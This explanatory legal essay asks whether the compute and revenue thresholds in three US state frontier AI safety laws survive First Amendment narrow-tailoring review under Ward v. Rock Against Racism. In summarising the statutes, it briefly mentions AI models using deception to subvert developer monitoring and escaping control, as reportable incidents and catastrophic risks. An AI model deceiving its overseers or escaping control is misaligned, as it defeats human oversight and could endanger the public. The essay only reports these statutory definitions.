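# Are compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws narrowly tailored under Ward v. Rock Against Racism?

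## What the thresholds are and when Ward's test applies to them

Frontier AI laws impose safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. US states have enacted three: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature rewrote in early 2026; and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) of July 2026. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements.

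A compute threshold of 10^26 training operations determines which developers have any duties under these laws, and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year determines which of those developers have the heavier duties. Legislators use compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is, because danger is hard to measure in advance and training operations are easier to count.

A developer may object that these duties burden speech protected by the First Amendment. If a court agrees and applies intermediate scrutiny, the middle level of review, it must ask whether the law is narrowly tailored. The Supreme Court explained in Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989) that a narrowly tailored law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary to serve the government's interest. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the compute and revenue thresholds in a frontier AI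 law meet that standard.

### Training compute

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easy to confuse with processor speed, which chipmakers give in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mistakenly spells out the unit of training compute as operations per second.

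Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts the text. The 6 comes from counting steps. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens, the result is:

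6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

That model is almost exactly at the statutory threshold. So is a model half the size trained on twice the data, since only the product of the two numbers matters. The estimate is rough. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use at a time. None of the three statutes prescribes this formula or any other, so a developer near the threshold has to choose its own method for calculating compute.

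The 10^26 figure comes from federal policy. CSIS traces the states' high compute thresholds to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Who the laws cover

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions. A specialised system, such as one that only forecasts weather, would therefore probably fall outside all three laws however much compute its training took.

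The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage does alone.

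That rule raises the question of whether a small firm that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) inherits the compute that the original developer used. In California and New York it seems not to, because both statutes define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The Illinois definition is shorter but most naturally reads the same way. The words "intends to use" also mean that a developer in California or New York can become a frontier developer while training is still under way.

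A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI. So a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold has only the lighter duties, until a company with $600 million in revenue takes control of it. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, because the model is below the compute threshold.

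New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. California and Illinois have no such exemption. A public university in Illinois, but not a private one, might still argue that it is not a "person" under the Act, because that definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

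Commentary on the RAISE Act from the winter of 2025–26 may be out of date, because the law has since been amended. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the original regulated "large developers" and had two alternative definitions of a frontier model, one of them based on 10^26 operations. The amendment, S. 8828, repealed that article and replaced it with one that has a single definition and California's two tiers. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027.

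### What each tier owes

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a means of contacting it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include cases where loss of control over a model causes death or injury, and cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

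Large frontier developers must do much more. Their main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of documented procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All three statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

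| Duty | Who owes it | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections for safety staff | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
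| Published framework, with yearly review | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, machine-readable |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | Large frontier developers | No | No | From January 2028 |
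| Disclosure statement and share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois differs from the other two mainly in requiring an audit. According to CSIS, earlier versions of the California and New York bills included third-party review, but legislators removed it.

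Each state authorises the civil penalties in the table only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish and report, but faces no fine under those clauses if it fails to. California does let safety employees sue any frontier developer for retaliation. A state could cite the lack of fines as evidence that the compute threshold alone imposes a light burden. A challenger could reply that a legal command to publish is a burden with or without a fine.

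A ruling on one of these laws would have effects well beyond one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national compliance standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. CSIS reports that similarly structured bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Why a developer might claim a burden on speech

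The most direct claim concerns compelled publication. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. Frameworks, transparency reports and the public summaries of Illinois audits are all compelled publications of this kind.

A developer could also argue that the duties make it more expensive to create and distribute something expressive. Courts have accepted a version of this argument for ordinary software. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, agreed that code can be speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld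 an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it conveyed.

By analogy, an AI developer would argue that a model, or the set of choices that shape its answers, is expressive, and that testing, audits, filings and fees all burden its release. This argument is especially strong in New York and Illinois, where a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's parameters or its outputs. A court that held it protects neither would reject this part of the challenge without reaching the thresholds. The claim about compelled publication would remain, because a framework or report is plainly written in the developer's own words.

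### O'Brien's four parts

The test for an incidental burden, a cost to speech from a law aimed at something else, comes from United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under its test, a law that incidentally restricts expression is valid if:

1. the law is within the government's constitutional power;
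2. it furthers an important or substantial governmental interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression; and
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

The thresholds mostly concern the last requirement, the fit between burden and interest. States have broad power to protect public safety, and few judges would deny that preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest. Whether federal law displaces these statutes is a separate dispute.

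The requirement that the interest be unrelated to expression may be more contentious. Neither a count of operations nor a revenue figure carries a message, but one of the listed dangers is "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which a model gives largely in words. A challenger could therefore argue that the state is worried about what models communicate, which would make a stricter test more likely. All three statutes exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

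The thresholds affect a law's fit because they determine which developers bear the duties and hence how much speech the law burdens. If the line is too broad, relatively benign models face unnecessary regulation, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Such a law is overinclusive. A law is underinclusive if it leaves out cases that pose the danger it addresses. Ward's phrase "substantially more" allows a law to burden somewhat more speech than necessary, although O'Brien's word "essential" suggests that any excess would invalidate it.

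### The other standards a court might choose

The analysis here assumes intermediate scrutiny of the O'Brien and Ward kind. The assumption is most secure for duties that cost time and money without dictating any words, such as submitting to an audit. It is less secure for duties to publish, which a court may judge under one of three other standards that Sokhansanj and Arnold describe:

- Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that regulate the content of speech, requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
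- The Central Hudson test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary.
- Zauderer review permits the government to compel purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, has been willing to apply the strictest of these tests. In 2024 it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation in categories set by the state. In another case it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk that children would see harmful content, partly because companies had to "opine" on that risk. By the same reasoning, SB 53's basic transparency report looks fairly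 safe because it is a list of facts, while the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge because they call for judgment. However, a federal district judge applied Central Hudson in March 2026, when xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data.

How much the thresholds matter depends on which standard a court applies. Under Zauderer, they would matter mainly to whether the law imposes an undue burden, and a state would have little trouble defending an approximate threshold. Under strict scrutiny, a court would ask whether a less restrictive threshold would serve the state's purpose as well, so an approximate one would be much harder to defend.

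## What Ward requires, step by step

O'Brien's fourth requirement is that a restriction on speech be no greater than essential, but the Supreme Court applies it more leniently than its wording suggests. A law can meet the requirement even if its drafters could have burdened speech a little less. The Court developed this test over five years, in cases about a protest camp, an air base and a rock concert, and gave it its present form in the last of these, *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989).

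### How the Court came to read "essential"

The Supreme Court's *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984) arose from a winter protest in Washington about homelessness. In 1982 the National Park Service gave the protesters a permit for two symbolic tent cities, with 20 tents in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, and 40 on the Mall. It refused to let them sleep in the tents because its regulations allowed camping only in designated campgrounds, and neither site had one. The federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the protesters 6–5, partly because it reasoned that the Service could protect the parks by limiting the size, length or frequency of demonstrations.

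The Supreme Court reversed. Justice White assumed for the sake of argument that sleeping in the tents was expressive, and treated the ban as a restriction on the time, place or manner of speech. Such a restriction must have a justification unrelated to what the speaker is saying, be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and leave open ample other ways to communicate. White wrote that the ban was valid if the parks "would be more exposed to harm" without it than with it. He conceded that the Service might have protected the parks better, and less clumsily, by also banning the tents and the round-the-clock vigils, but held that the "perhaps imperfect" protection of the sleeping ban was enough. The D.C. Circuit had suggested less restrictive measures, but White thought these reflected only a disagreement about how much protection the parks needed, which judges had neither the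 authority nor the competence to settle.

White tolerated a partial remedy, and the Court later said in Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015) that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once. Both points help a state whose compute threshold misses some dangerous models.

Clark also explains why cases about camps and concerts matter to a law about AI development. A time, place or manner rule directly limits when, where or how people may speak, while O'Brien's test covers laws aimed at conduct that affect speech only incidentally. White argued in a footnote that it would be odd to review laws aimed at conduct more strictly than direct limits on speech, and concluded that the two tests differ little, if at all. Justice Marshall dissented from the result but agreed on this point. O'Brien's test does not formally require ample alternative channels, but a court can take its tailoring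 rules from either line of cases.

The Supreme Court took up the remaining word, "essential", a year later in *United States v. Albertini* (1985). In 1972, Albertini and a companion had got into Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii and poured animal blood over secret documents. The base commander sent him a letter forbidding him to return without written permission. Nine years later he came to the base's annual open house, where his friends handed out leaflets against the nuclear arms race while he took photographs. A judge sentenced him to three months in prison for re-entering the base.

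Albertini argued that keeping him out was not essential to security because he had disrupted nothing and the base had other security measures in place that day. Justice O'Connor agreed that his exclusion was not essential "in any absolute sense", since the military could presumably have given him a police escort. But she thought that was the wrong question, because an incidental burden on speech is no greater than essential so long as the rule "promotes a substantial government interest that would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation".

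O'Connor added that courts must evaluate such rules by their general effect. A party cannot defeat a neutral rule merely by contending that an exception in its own case would do no harm. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on data from which it has removed all the dangerous chemistry and biology, and can prove that the model is harmless. Under Albertini, that proof alone would not defeat the compute threshold, because the state could answer that it regulates large models in general.

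The rule has a limit that the facts of the case make easy to miss. The commander had barred Albertini by letter because of something he had done, so the people with such letters were a fairly accurate list of security risks. A compute threshold instead selects developers by a proxy, so a state that relies on the threshold's general effect needs to know something about the models above it as a group.

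### The bandshell case

New York City's trouble with Rock Against Racism was noise. The group sponsored a yearly concert at the Naumberg Bandshell in Central Park, close to a lawn that the city had set aside for quiet recreation and within earshot of the apartments on Central Park West. At the 1984 concert, officials monitored the volume, issued two citations and eventually shut off the power, and the audience then became abusive. At some other sponsors' events, the crowd couldn't hear properly because the equipment was too weak or the technicians had too little experience outdoors. In 1986 the city adopted a guideline that required every performer to use a sound system and a sound technician supplied by the city.

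A trial judge heard five days of testimony and upheld the guideline. The Second Circuit reversed because the city had not shown that the guideline was the least intrusive way to control the volume. It suggested that the city could instead tell the group's own technician to stay below a set level, install a device that limited the volume, or, as a last resort, cut the power.

Justice Kennedy, writing for five members of the Supreme Court, held that the Second Circuit had erred in "sifting through all the available or imagined alternative means" of controlling the sound. A rule of this kind must be narrowly tailored, but it need not be the least restrictive or least intrusive means. Kennedy then restated O'Connor's formula from Albertini, with the limit that the government may not burden substantially more speech than is necessary. A rule therefore fails if much of its burden on speech does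 not advance the government's goals.

A court can apply the formula and its limit as two questions:

1. Would the government achieve its interest less effectively without the rule?
2. Does a substantial portion of the burden on speech fail to advance the government's goal?

A rule is narrowly tailored if the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no.

### Applying the two questions

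The first question compares the rule with having no rule at all, and most laws pass it. In Ward, the city could point to complaints that followed when Rock Against Racism used its own equipment. Kennedy also counted the city's second interest, making sure that audiences could hear, even though no one had found this group's concerts too quiet. He considered the "overall problem" across all the varied groups that used the bandshell. The guideline passed because the city could reasonably have concluded that its interests would suffer without it, and the city did not have to prove that conclusion right.

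For a frontier AI law, the state would have to show that published frameworks, incident reports or audits help reduce catastrophic risk. Where the threshold is set would hardly matter at this stage, because even a poorly chosen threshold that covers some dangerous models would reduce risk more than having no law.

The position of the threshold matters to the second question. Kennedy gave the example of a city that bans all handbills to prevent litter or fraud. The ban suppresses a great deal of speech that causes neither, so it is too broad. The bandshell guideline, by contrast, dealt with amplification, which caused the trouble, and let the concerts go on. Kennedy relied heavily on the trial judge's finding that the city's technician followed each sponsor's wishes about the sound mix, the balance between instruments and voices. Because of that practice, the guideline had no material effect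 on the performers' artistic control. Kennedy wrote that the group's objection would have had considerable force if the guideline had substantially harmed the performers' ability to get the sound they wanted.

How much of the burden is wasted depends on how many harmless speakers the rule reaches and how heavily it burdens each one. A state can make up for a rough threshold by keeping the duties light or by enforcing them with care. Enforcement matters because the technician's deference to sponsors in Ward came from city policy, not the text of the guideline. An attorney general could therefore help defend the law by issuing clear guidance on how to count training operations.

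The Court did not say how much is "substantial" or what a judge should count, and the choice of what to count can change the answer. Suppose a law covers ten developers, and four of them have models that could not contribute to a catastrophe. Counting developers, 40% of the burden does nothing to prevent one. But suppose each of those four has only the basic duties and spends $50,000 on them, while each of the other six spends $2 million on frameworks and risk assessments. Counting dollars, the share is $200,000 out of $12.2 million, or less than 2%. A challenger would therefore count developers, and the state would count dollars. Neither measure is quite right, because the burden that Kennedy examined was a loss of control over expression.

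### Decibel limits and compute thresholds

While developing the bandshell guideline, the city considered a fixed decibel limit for all performers but rejected it because the same decibel level affects listeners differently as air temperature, foliage and audience size change.

A developer could use this reasoning to challenge a compute threshold. How dangerous a model is after 10^26 operations also depends on factors such as the training data, the efficiency of the training method and the safeguards around the finished model. The developer might argue that the legislature should not have expected one number to suit every model, since the parks department recognized that one number would not suit every concert.

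The state has a good reply, because the Supreme Court did not hold that a fixed limit would have been invalid. It recited the city's reasons and deferred to the city's choice, and a legislature that reasonably preferred a number could claim the same deference. The Second Circuit had proposed a volume limit as the less intrusive option because it would have let performers control their own mixing board. With a fixed number, people can also know in advance whether a law covers them. The dissenters in Ward objected to the city's alternative, which left the sound to the judgment of an official at the controls.

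The comparison makes compute look like a more direct measure than it is, because a decibel meter measures the noise that neighbours complain about, while training compute is more like an amplifier's wattage, which indicates how loud the music could be. *Restoring Less-Speech-Restrictive Alternatives After Ward v Rock Against Racism* (Tasso, 1997) describes a closer match, the Second Circuit's decision in Carew-Reid v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority (1990). New York's transit authority had banned amplifiers on subway platforms because musicians who used them routinely exceeded 85 decibels and interfered with police communications and the work of track crews. Carew-Reid, a street musician, argued that amplified music does not have to be loud and that the authority could have prohibited anything above 85 decibels instead. The Second Circuit upheld the ban and declined to consider the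 alternative.

A developer who says that a large model does not have to be dangerous is making Carew-Reid's argument, and the decision rejecting that argument binds New York's federal trial courts. But that precedent may now be weaker, because the Supreme Court held in McCullen v. Coakley (2014) that a government must show it seriously considered less burdensome alternatives.

A fixed numerical limit can also fail narrow tailoring. In *United States v. Doe* (1992), the D.C. Circuit reversed the conviction of Diane Nomad, who beat a drum in Lafayette Park in January 1991 to protest the Gulf War. A regulation for national parks prohibited playing a musical instrument louder than 60 decibels at 50 feet, and the police recorded more than 70. The government could forbid excessive noise, but it had put nothing in the record to show that 60 decibels was excessive in that park. The defense had evidence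 that one person talking loudly in the courtroom exceeded 60 decibels, and that the manual for the police's sound meters compared 60 decibels to background music.

The D.C. Circuit observed that the regulation belonged to a set written for wilderness parks, with rules on campfires and food storage, and it left open whether 60 decibels might be a suitable limit in Yellowstone. A challenger would compare this to the 10^26 figure, which the states took from a 2023 federal executive order. The comparison holds only partly, because the executive order dealt with the same subject as the state laws, whereas Lafayette Park and Yellowstone have little in common. But the case shows that, at least in the D.C. Circuit, the deference in Ward does not extend to an unexplained number. That court's decisions do not bind courts in the three states.

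Doe also shows a way around the general-effect rule. Nomad won because the limit made no sense for a whole setting, a busy city park already full of traffic and tourists, not because she showed that her own drum was harmless. A developer would likewise do better to argue that the threshold works badly for a recognisable class of models than to argue that one model is harmless.

### Marshall's dissent

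Justice Marshall, joined by Justices Brennan and Stevens, thought the majority in Ward had given courts a standard they could not apply. To decide whether a rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary, a judge has to know how much is necessary, and the obvious way to find out is to consider the alternatives. But the majority had faulted the Second Circuit for doing so and told it to defer to the city on how much control of volume was appropriate and how to achieve it. In Marshall's view, a rule would now survive if it advanced the government's interest even slightly. He predicted that cities would defend bans on handbills as the most effective way to prevent litter. He also noted that the National Park Service, which had experience with thousands of events, controlled noise with the same methods New York called unworkable: monitoring the sound, talking to the sponsors and, if necessary,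 turning off the power.

Scholars made similar complaints. Shegerian (1992) wrote in *A Sign of the Times* that the Court had effectively abolished the narrow tailoring requirement for rules of this kind.

Kennedy's limiting sentence, the source of the second question, answers part of the objection. A judge can apply it without imagining a different law, by asking whether a substantial part of the speech that the existing law burdens does not contribute to the problem. A ban on handbills fails because it suppresses a great deal of speech that causes no litter, so Marshall's prediction about handbills does not follow from the majority's test.

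His argument was stronger about how heavily a rule burdens speakers than about how broadly it applies. Suppose a state makes the developer of a dangerous model publish a 500-page risk assessment when 50 pages would inform the public almost as well. Each additional page advances the goal a little, so on a literal reading of Kennedy's sentence, the whole burden serves the goal. Only a comparison with the shorter document would reveal the excess, and the majority discouraged that comparison.

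Thresholds mainly raise the question of breadth, because they determine which developers a law covers. A court can assess this without comparing one threshold with another, by asking how many of those developers have models that pose the danger. The hard part is the factual question of which models are dangerous. Marshall's objection is a more serious problem for disputes about what the duties themselves require.

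The lower courts nevertheless largely bore out his worry about deference. According to Tasso, almost all the federal appeals courts stopped their inquiry once the government had shown that a content-neutral rule advanced a significant interest. The Eighth Circuit upheld a ban on soliciting drivers in the roadway, although an expert had presented an eight-point plan for doing it safely. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reviewed a sound amplification ordinance in a similar way in 1991. The D.C. Circuit was the exception, because it weighed the speech burdened against the interest served. In 1995 it refused to apply a ban on soliciting donations on the National Mall, partly because the Park Service could have confined solicitation to permitted events. Tasso proposed a compromise in which courts would examine alternatives only when a rule bans an entire medium of speech. Frontier AI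 duties would not meet that condition, since they regulate the release of models without banning it. All these decisions predate McCullen, so a court today would probably be less deferential than most circuits were in 1997.

In his dissent, Marshall also called the guideline a prior restraint, meaning a system in which officials can censor speech before anyone hears it, because the city's technician controlled each song as it was played. Kennedy answered that the guideline gave officials no authority to forbid speech. A developer might use Marshall's argument against the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require before deployment. Its success would depend largely on whether officials have discretion to reject a statement or simply receive it.

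### From parks and bases to private companies

All three cases concerned public property, and the justices gave this as a reason for deference. White did not want judges to replace the Park Service as manager of the nation's parks, and O'Connor was even less willing to have them manage military bases. In its brief supporting New York City, the Justice Department (1988) argued that requiring the least restrictive alternative would be completely unworkable for limits on expression in public parks. No state agency manages the data centres where companies train AI models, so a challenger could argue that courts owe the government this deference only when it manages its own property. Marshall made a related point in Ward, objecting that Albertini involved a military base, which is not a place traditionally dedicated to free expression.

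The argument has some force against Clark and Albertini, but less against Ward. Kennedy declined to consider whether the city had special rights as the owner of a stage. He treated the bandshell as a public forum, where the First Amendment protects speakers, and the guideline as an ordinary regulation of noise. If the city had that much latitude in a public forum, it is hard to see why the test should change when the speaker is on private land.

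The Court has since applied the same formula to private companies. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a federal law that barred companies from providing services to the video platform TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They then used Ward's test and rejected TikTok's proposed alternatives because the government has latitude in designing solutions. The case is less useful to a state because the justices gave substantial deference to the federal government's judgment on national security and foreign policy, and a state legislature has a much weaker claim to such deference. They also described their analysis as narrowly focused because the technology was new and they had little time.

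Later that year, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Supreme Court (2025) upheld a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to verify that their visitors were adults. The majority repeated that a regulation need not be the least restrictive means and that its validity does not depend on whether judges agree with the legislature about the best method. It also described intermediate scrutiny as "deferential but not toothless". As an example of a rule that would fail, it gave a requirement that visitors prove their age with an affidavit from a biological parent, which Texas conceded it could not impose.

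Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, argues that the decision is narrow. It rested on the majority's view that the material was only partly protected, because states may keep it from children. A safety framework is a company's own account of its work, which a developer would say is fully protected. That difference mainly affects whether intermediate scrutiny applies. If a court applies it, nothing in Paxton suggests a different tailoring test for other private speakers.

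It is less certain how much a court applying the test should defer to the government. The First Circuit (2002) vacated a trial judge's judgment on Newport, Rhode Island's restrictions on music at a nightclub because the record did not support his finding that they were narrowly tailored. A court reviewing a frontier AI law would probably be similarly demanding, asking Ward's two questions but deferring less to a legislature than to a parks department running a park. The developer would first have to show that the law burdens something expressive, as White noted in Clark. The state would then have to justify the burden.

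## Harmless models the thresholds catch

The second question under Ward is whether a substantial portion of a law's burden on speech fails to advance the government's goal. To answer it for a compute threshold, a court needs to know how many models are above the threshold, how many of those are harmless, and how much of the burden falls on developers of the harmless ones. Here, a model counts as harmless if it could not contribute materially to a catastrophe as the statutes define one, even if it can do real damage in other ways, such as by giving bad legal advice.

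### How many models are above 10^26

Published accounts disagree about whether the laws cover any existing models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* places the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concludes that no existing model meets it. It also estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model that meets the threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported that a few models had reached the threshold by 2025.

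The available data support the law firm. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from a research institute that tracks AI development, identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025. An Epoch AI table from around mid-2025 puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, so the model would still be above the threshold if the estimate were four times too high. The table puts only one other model above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. That figure is speculative, and the plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be below the threshold.

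The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models have probably exceeded that, but frontier developers now publish fewer details about training, so outsiders have to infer compute from hardware, costs or test scores. Epoch AI warns that its most speculative estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

Anyone who wants a total for December 2026 therefore has to use a forecast. In May 2025, Epoch AI started with the largest training run of each coming year, and estimated how much companies would spend on the hardware, how much computing power a dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then placed the year's other models below the largest one, roughly in the pattern that models have followed since 2010, and counted those above each threshold. The median forecast for 10^26 was 10 models by 2026, about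 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Two other scenarios show how far the totals depend on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leaders:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | New models near the frontier in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 11 |
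| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 56 |

In this table, a model is "near the frontier" if its training used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. The median scenario assumes that investment in the largest run triples every year. Spending has kept up with that rate so far. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although those figures cover more than training.

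A litigant should be careful with these totals, because they do not show how many developers have duties. They are cumulative, so they include models since withdrawn. They also leave out variants. Epoch AI counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, whereas the state laws require a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. The number of reports could therefore grow faster than the forecast, and the number of frameworks more slowly, since a company needs only one framework for all its frontier models.

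Ward's test concerns a proportion, so low numbers give the state only limited help. A law that covered 500 developers could pass if most of their models were dangerous, even if one that covered only five would fail because all their models were harmless. The numbers are better evidence that legislators tried to limit the law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. The Epoch AI table already had 33 models above a tenth of that threshold, the level in the European Union's AI Act, in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate paper, forecasts between 103 and 306 above that level by the end of 2028.

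### Why compute is a rough proxy for danger

More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and the relationship is fairly close. When a developer does not disclose its compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Errors of this size are modest for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude between models, but they could easily put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

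Those tests measure general ability, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous. A model could contribute to a catastrophe in the statutory sense only if its safeguards failed and it either had specific knowledge of weapons or computer intrusion or could act on its own for long periods. A developer can change any of these without changing the compute much. Evidence that compute predicts general ability therefore gives little support for the further inference from general ability to danger.

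Even the first step is becoming less reliable as developers change how they train models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it had found better returns in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training run. A threshold set between those two amounts of compute would have covered the older, weaker model and missed its successor.

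The threshold also stays fixed while the largest models grow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its report *AI in 2030* calculates that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was published. With Grok 4 as the starting point, that would be 5 × 10^29 operations, or 5,000 times the threshold. In the median forecast above, a model trained with 10^26 operations is at the frontier in 2025 but only average among notable models in 2030. Of the roughly 155 models that would first exceed the threshold in 2028 and 2029, only about 20 would be near the frontier.

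Developers also learn to train more efficiently, so the other 135 models aren't necessarily harmless, although a challenger would say they are. Epoch AI cites estimates that the ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute improves by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 would be about as capable as one trained in 2025 with 10^27, twice the compute used for Grok 4. If Grok 4 was capable enough to worry a legislature, an average model in 2029 should worry it more.

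The disagreement is over whether danger depends on what a model can do or on what it adds to the models already available. If ten stronger models are on the market, one more mediocre model gives a terrorist little new help. But the statutes favour judging a model by what it can do. Their exclusion for publicly accessible information does not cover what other foundation models supply, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answers. A court could still ask whether that choice makes sense once hundreds of models have exceeded the threshold, which is one reason states may need to update the threshold.

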